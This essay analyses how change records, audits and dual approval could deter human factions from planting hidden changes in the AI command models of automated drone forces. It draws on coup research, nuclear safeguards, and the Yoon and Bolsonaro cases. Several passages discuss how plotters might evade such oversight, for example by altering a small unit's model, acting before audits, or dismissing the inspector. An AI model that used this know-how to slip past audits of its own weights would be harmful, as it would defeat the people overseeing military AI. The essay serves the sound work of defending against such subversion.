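Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. According to Lawfare, he considers whether to see a coup as a battle, an election within the military, or a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what the others do. He favours the last. Soldiers can't easily tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses the danger of picking the wrong side. They therefore tend to back whoever they expect other soldiers to back.

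In episode 46 of the AXRP podcast, Tom Davidson of Forethought describes two tactics that coup plotters use. They seize a radio station and announce that they have already won, or they gather the senior officers, declare that everyone in the room has agreed, and watch to see whether anyone objects. A minority can win this way if the people opposed to it never learn that they are the majority.

Early exposure should probably hurt a conventional plot, although this is an inference from Singh's theory and not one of his findings. A plotter has to sound out other officers before he can claim their support, and any of them might report him. If he approaches 20 people and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting him, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. After public exposure, every soldier would also know that the others know about the plot, which would make its success look less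 inevitable.

Automation removes most of this danger for the plotter. Forethought warns that AI systems could develop new weapons for a faction without human workers who might report it. If only three people need to know about change 417, the chance that at least one reports it falls from 64 per cent to 14. Three monthly audits, each with a 25 per cent chance of finding the change, would bring the total risk of discovery back to 64 per cent. On these invented figures, auditing the record adds about as much risk as the 17 people whom the plotter no longer has to trust.

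Davidson thinks a faction might need only 10 per cent of an automated force if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A faction could then put its change into the model of one small unit, where a busy inspector general would be less likely to look. Inspectors general should therefore choose which models to audit by what each could do in a coup, even if it runs on only 30 drones.

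Singh's data also suggest that the model above may understate the record's deterrent effect, since it assumes that every undiscovered plot succeeds, while about half of coups fail. If an undiscovered attempt had an even chance of success, and failure carried the same chance of punishment as discovery, the p needed to deter a plotter with q at 30 per cent and L = G would fall from 77 to 54 per cent. If punishment were instead certain, any chance of discovery would be enough.

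But hundreds of groups still tried. Perhaps they valued success more than they feared the penalty, thought their own odds were better than even, or expected to lose everything if they did nothing. Any of these would make a group harder to deter. Machines that obey a single office would also make an attempt more likely to succeed, because they would not wait to see which side was winning.

### What nuclear inspectors try to do

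Nuclear safeguards rest on the same idea of deterrence through inspection. In the early 1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency produced INFCIRC/153, its model agreement for countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement's aims are timely detection of the diversion of nuclear material and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". Each country keeps accounts of its material, and the agency's inspectors check these against the material itself. Comparing the change record with the weights in the drones is a very similar check.

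The agency sets its goals for how quickly to detect a diversion roughly by how long a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts. Its traditional goal is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor. The goal is three months for the same materials in spent fuel, which a country would first have to process, and a year for natural and low-enriched uranium.

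An army could set its audit intervals in the same way, with monthly audits for models that accept or relay orders and yearly ones for models that sort photographs. But altered weights, like a finished bomb, need no further processing. A faction could use an altered command model in a coup as soon as the drones had loaded it.

The army can create the missing delay by running a new command model beside the old one for 90 days, while the old one still decides which orders are valid. Three monthly audits during that period would have a 58 per cent chance of finding a harmful change before it could take effect. The army could also freeze changes to order-handling models for three months before an election. Urgent patches for jamming or navigation could go ahead if they did not alter the program that checks orders.

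The history of nuclear safeguards gives mixed evidence on deterrence. Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, largely at undeclared sites, while inspectors visited the declared ones. A training log has the same weakness if some runs are never entered in it. In 1992 and 1993, inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. Other countries negotiated and imposed sanctions, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, so detection without effective enforcement did not stop it. Most countries under safeguards never tried to build a bomb, but many probably never wanted one.

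The agency has an advantage over an inspector general because the government under inspection cannot dismiss the agency's head, and other countries decide on the penalty. The government can expel the agency's inspectors, but it still faces some chance of punishment when it is the culprit.

### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on 3 December 2024. Lawmakers got past armed soldiers and police into the National Assembly and voted against martial law, which lasted about six hours. A court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026. UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* reports that a ruling on his appeal is due on 26 January 2027 and that prosecutors want the death penalty. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) reports that his prime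 minister received 15 years.

A second case against Yoon concerns his order to send military drones to Pyongyang in secret. An appellate court cut his sentence to 23 years on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). Prosecutors said he wanted to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. The court also reduced the sentence of his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 23 years and that of the head of military counterintelligence to ten, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

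The flights took place around October 2024, so an overseer who could read the drone command's records would have had about two months to find them. She might not have recognised them as part of a plot. Yoon's lawyers say the flights were a response to the balloons full of rubbish that North Korea had been sending south. The stated purpose of Change 417 was also innocent.

Yoon took records seriously only after he had declared martial law, when they could no longer deter him. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports a final ruling that he falsified the martial law proclamation to hide a breach of procedure and later destroyed it. He also faced a charge of telling an army commander to delete records from secure military phones, according to The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence*.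 A witnessed log would have preserved proof that the document existed, even after he destroyed it. But the prospect of prison did not stop him from declaring martial law, even though South Korea had already convicted two former presidents for a coup.

In Brazil, the Supreme Court sentenced former president Jair Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months for plotting a coup after he lost the 2022 election. His supporters attacked government buildings on 8 January 2023. The commanders of the army and the air force later told investigators that they had refused to take part. Their refusal may have been a bigger obstacle to the coup than any fear of a later trial, and an automated force would remove that obstacle.

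Punishment in Brazil has remained uncertain for years after the event. In April 2026 Congress overrode a presidential veto and passed a law that cuts sentences for coup-related crimes. At least 455 people could benefit, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lula Party Rejects Coup Amnesty* (2026). A judge suspended the law the day after it was promulgated, and the Supreme Court began voting on it on 4 December. *Two Brazil Justices Back Coup Sentence Cuts* (Petrov, 2026) reports that two justices had supported it. The law may do little for Bolsonaro himself because it denies leaders some of its benefits, as Tarde's *Bolsonaro livre?* explains.

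Bolsonaro's better hope was a pardon from his son Flávio, who ran for president in October 2026. President Lula's victory ended that plan, according to *Vitória de Lula enterra planos de indulto para Bolsonaro* (Borges, 2026). The Supreme Court might have annulled a pardon anyway, as it did in 2023 with one that Bolsonaro had given to a convicted ally (Neves, 2026, *Flávio Bolsonaro pode tirar o pai da prisão se virar presidente?*). To estimate q, a Brazilian plotter in 2022 would have had to guess who would win an election four years away and how judges would rule on any pardon that followed.

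Both attempts failed, which is why the trials came so soon. Leaders who succeed usually stay out of court, so trials alone are weak evidence of how often plotters are punished. One exception is Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power in South Korea in 1979 and 1980 and was convicted in 1996, after democracy had returned. He was pardoned and released the next year. A change record with copies abroad or in several institutions might survive long enough for such a late trial, but the prospect of a trial 16 years later will deter few plotters.

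### Which plotters have something to fear

The plotters with the most power over the army also have the most influence over whether and how they are punished. The table applies the model to four kinds of plotter, again with invented values and with a 25 per cent chance of discovery in each monthly audit.

| Plotter | Gain, as a multiple of the penalty | Chance of punishment | p must exceed | Monthly audits needed | Likely effect of the record |
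|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior insider | 0.2 | 90% | 18% | 1 | Deters |
| Contractor's manager | 0.5 | 80% | 38% | 2 | Usually deters |
| Senior officers | 1 | 30% | 77% | 6 | Deters slow plots, otherwise informs |
| Head of government | 3 | 5% | 98% | 15 | Informs at best |

A junior engineer acting alone has little to gain and nobody to protect him. The record would include his name, account and data, so he should expect to be discovered and punished. That prospect is less likely to deter a foreign agent who plans to leave the country before the first audit, or a fanatic who doesn't mind being caught. In those cases, the record mainly helps limit the damage.

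A contractor's managers could lose their business. The army can cancel the contract, keep a deposit and bar the company from future work without waiting for a criminal trial, so part of the penalty is close to certain. That penalty is much less certain if the managers work for a faction inside the government that awards the contracts. The record also doesn't protect against a loyalty that the company planted before delivery.

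Senior officers can influence who approves changes, who inspects them and how secret the entries are, so they can try to lower both p and q before they begin. The record works best against them indirectly, by deterring accomplices, because they still need an engineer and two signatures. An accomplice takes a similar risk of prison for a much smaller reward, such as a promotion. If he values the promotion at a fifth of the penalty and puts the chance of punishment at 30 per cent, a p above 40 per cent would deter him. Reaching that level takes two audits, compared with the six needed to deter his superior.

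A head of government can dismiss the inspector general and pardon his accomplices, so the full 15 audits in the table would probably never take place. If he removed the inspector general after two months and nobody replaced her, p would stop at 44 per cent, and any further risk of discovery would come only from other overseers and insiders. The record could still inform a legislature, a court or the voters while they had power to act. Its clearest effect may be on his subordinates, who can't be sure that he will stay in office or pardon them.

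The record does nothing at all if the law already makes the machines obey one person, since there is then no secret to discover.

### When both approvers are in the plot

How much dual control and the record each help depends on who is in the plot. Suppose an honest officer has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the planted messages and refusing to sign, and each monthly audit again has a 25 per cent chance of finding them. The table gives the chance that the harmful change gets through and is still undiscovered six months later.

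| People in the plot | Dual control alone | Record alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | 25% | 18% | 4% |
| The engineer and one officer | 50% | 18% | 9% |
| The engineer and both officers | 100% | 18% | 18% |

If both officers are in the plot, the record is the army's only protection. The 18 per cent rises to 75 per cent if the faction acts after one month, so the record protects much less against a fast plot than an honest officer would.

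The two safeguards also reinforce each other, which the table doesn't show. Dual control forces a faction to recruit a second officer, and each approach to a candidate might be reported. The record makes candidates harder to recruit, because an officer who signs knows that his name, the time and the list of files he opened will stay with the data for years, and that neither he nor his accomplice can remove them.

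The record could also set the two officers against each other. Once an audit begins, the first to confess may get a lighter sentence. Investigators might otherwise not know whether to believe him, but the record lets them check his story against the messages, the abandoned run and the times of the signatures. Each officer therefore has to worry that the other might confess first, which gives him a reason to stay out of the plot. A faction with strong personal loyalties might be able to ignore that risk.

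### Officers who leave it to the inspector

A record could make the army less safe if officers trusted it too much. An officer who has 40,000 messages to review while aircraft wait on the flight line may sign quickly because she believes an inspector will look at the change later. The inspector may then spend less time on it because two officers have already approved it.

Suppose the record makes officers less careful, and each honest officer's chance of noticing the messages falls from 50 to 20 per cent. An engineer acting alone would then get his change approved 64 per cent of the time instead of 25. If the faction acts after one month, one audit reduces this to 48 per cent, still almost twice the risk with careful officers and no record. The audits make up for the officers' carelessness only in the fourth month, when the risk falls to 20 per cent. Because the record would make fast plots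 easier and slow ones harder, a faction would choose to act quickly.

It is unclear how much approving officers would relax. The army can find out by testing them with planted changes, much as airport security services add images of fake weapons to the X-rays that screeners examine. A small team outside the chain of approval submits a change with harmful messages in its data. If both officers sign, the system blocks the change from loading and alerts their superior. The team gives a witness a salted hash of its plan beforehand, so that nobody caught in a real plot can later claim it was a test.

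The same team can test the inspectors with changes that appear in the record but never reach a drone. The results would replace the invented 25 per cent with a measured rate. If inspectors found ten of 40 planted changes in their monthly audits, the true rate would probably be between about 14 and 40 per cent. The chance of discovery over six months would then be between about 60 and 95 per cent, if each audit were independent. A real faction might hide its change better than the testers do, so the army should treat the measured rate as an upper estimate.
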